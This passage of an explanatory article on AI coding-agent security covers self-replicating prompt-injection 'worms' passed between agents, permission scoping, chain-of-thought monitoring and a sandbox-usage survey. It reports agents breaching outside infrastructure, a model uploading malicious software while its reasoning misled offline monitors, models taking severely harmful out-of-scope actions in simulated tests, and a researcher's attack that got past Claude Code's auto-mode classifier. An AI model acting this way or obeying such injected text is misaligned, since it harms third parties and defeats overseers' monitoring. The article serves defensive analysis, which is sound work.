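Green compares this to a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. A worm needs a payload that takes control of a system, and a way for that system to pass the payload on. Here the payload would be text that hijacks an agent, which would then pass the text to the next agent. In a passage that Willison quotes, Green imagines email, Slack and shared documents in place of the package cache, and people's personal agents in place of the training runs. The text could spread even if each agent had its own sandbox. OpenAI's alignment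 researchers have shown that models will pass on such self-replicating instructions, though Green notes that nobody has yet seen such an attack in the wild.

A research operator has a fairly good reply. Bug-fixing agents don't need to write anything that other agents can read, so the operator can make the cache read-only and keep each agent's results separate. Personal assistants are harder to protect because they have to read and send messages to do what their owners want.

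Limits on what an agent may do can reduce the damage in that case. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, separates whether an agent can reach a resource from what it may do there. In its example, an agent could call a reservation service, and nothing limited whose reservations it could act on. CoSAI wants each permission to specify who is acting, what they may do, on which resource and under what conditions. If an agent delegates work to another, the second agent's authority should never be wider than the first's. A hijacked assistant with such limits could still forward a hostile message to a colleague, but it couldn't cancel other people's reservations.

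### Relying on monitoring or the model's behaviour

OpenAI and Anthropic both work hard on detecting bad behaviour and training models not to attempt it. OpenAI has expanded its monitoring of its models' written reasoning (the chain of thought). It says the system it had running by 26 August would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its coding product cut agents' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure to less than 1% of the baseline rate.

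OpenAI ran these tests after learning what the agents had done, and it has a commercial reason to show that its public products are safer than its research environment. The September incident is a more realistic test of the monitoring. The alert arrived quickly, but the agent wasn't contained until someone stopped the run.

A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can also be misled by it. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public package repository while repeatedly describing the real internet as a simulation. Anthropic found that its new offline monitors would have missed this, because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that no real harm was taking place, but its live blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably in tests.

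Newer models behave better, but not well enough to replace an isolation boundary. Anthropic built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic warns that these results may not carry over to real systems.

An automated reviewer can block actions that would stop an attack. Willison reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger attacked Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier decides which actions to allow, and claimed success in 80% of attempts. In a few runs, Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command. Rehberger recommends running unattended agents in a container, virtual machine or operating system sandbox, with limited egress and no access to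 users' keys.

The case for better-behaved models is strongest where a boundary has to allow the agent's traffic. A network rule can't distinguish a useful message to a colleague from a hostile one, because both go to the same destination. A monitor might catch the hostile message, and a well-trained model might not send it. But a rule that blocks the connection works even if the model mistakes a real environment for a simulation and its reasoning misleads the monitor too.

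### How many people use a sandbox

Many people who run coding agents on their own computers don't use an isolation environment. Before building his microVM sandbox, Prasakis surveyed 80 people online about their habits. The 68 who used coding agents answered the question "Have you used an isolation environment for AI coding agents?"

| Answer | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Currently use one | 26 | 38.2% |
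| Used one but stopped | 7 | 10.3% |
| Never used one | 35 | 51.5% |

Even in a random sample of this size, a result of 38% would be compatible with a true rate between about 28% and 50%. This sample wasn't random, because Prasakis recruited people through his professional contacts, a startup community in Zurich and groups at Georgia Tech. A third of the agent users worked in cybersecurity. He thinks actual use is probably much lower.

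The survey's wording, on the other hand, may understate sandbox use. Seven of the people who had "never" used an isolation environment also said that the sandbox built into their coding agent was sufficient. If all seven had it switched on, 33 of the 68 agent users, or nearly half, were running agents in some kind of sandbox. The survey didn't ask how strict those sandboxes were, so someone running an agent in a container with unrestricted internet access could count as a user. It also covered individuals, not companies that run agents on clusters.

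Of the 35 people who had never used an isolation environment, 21 said they had never considered it and 11 didn't know of any good options. Only four had looked into it and found it too difficult. Difficulty mattered more to people who had used one. Among the 33 current and former users, eight complained about having to set everything up again and eight about getting network connections to work. Six of the seven who had stopped said the security benefit wasn't worth the effort.
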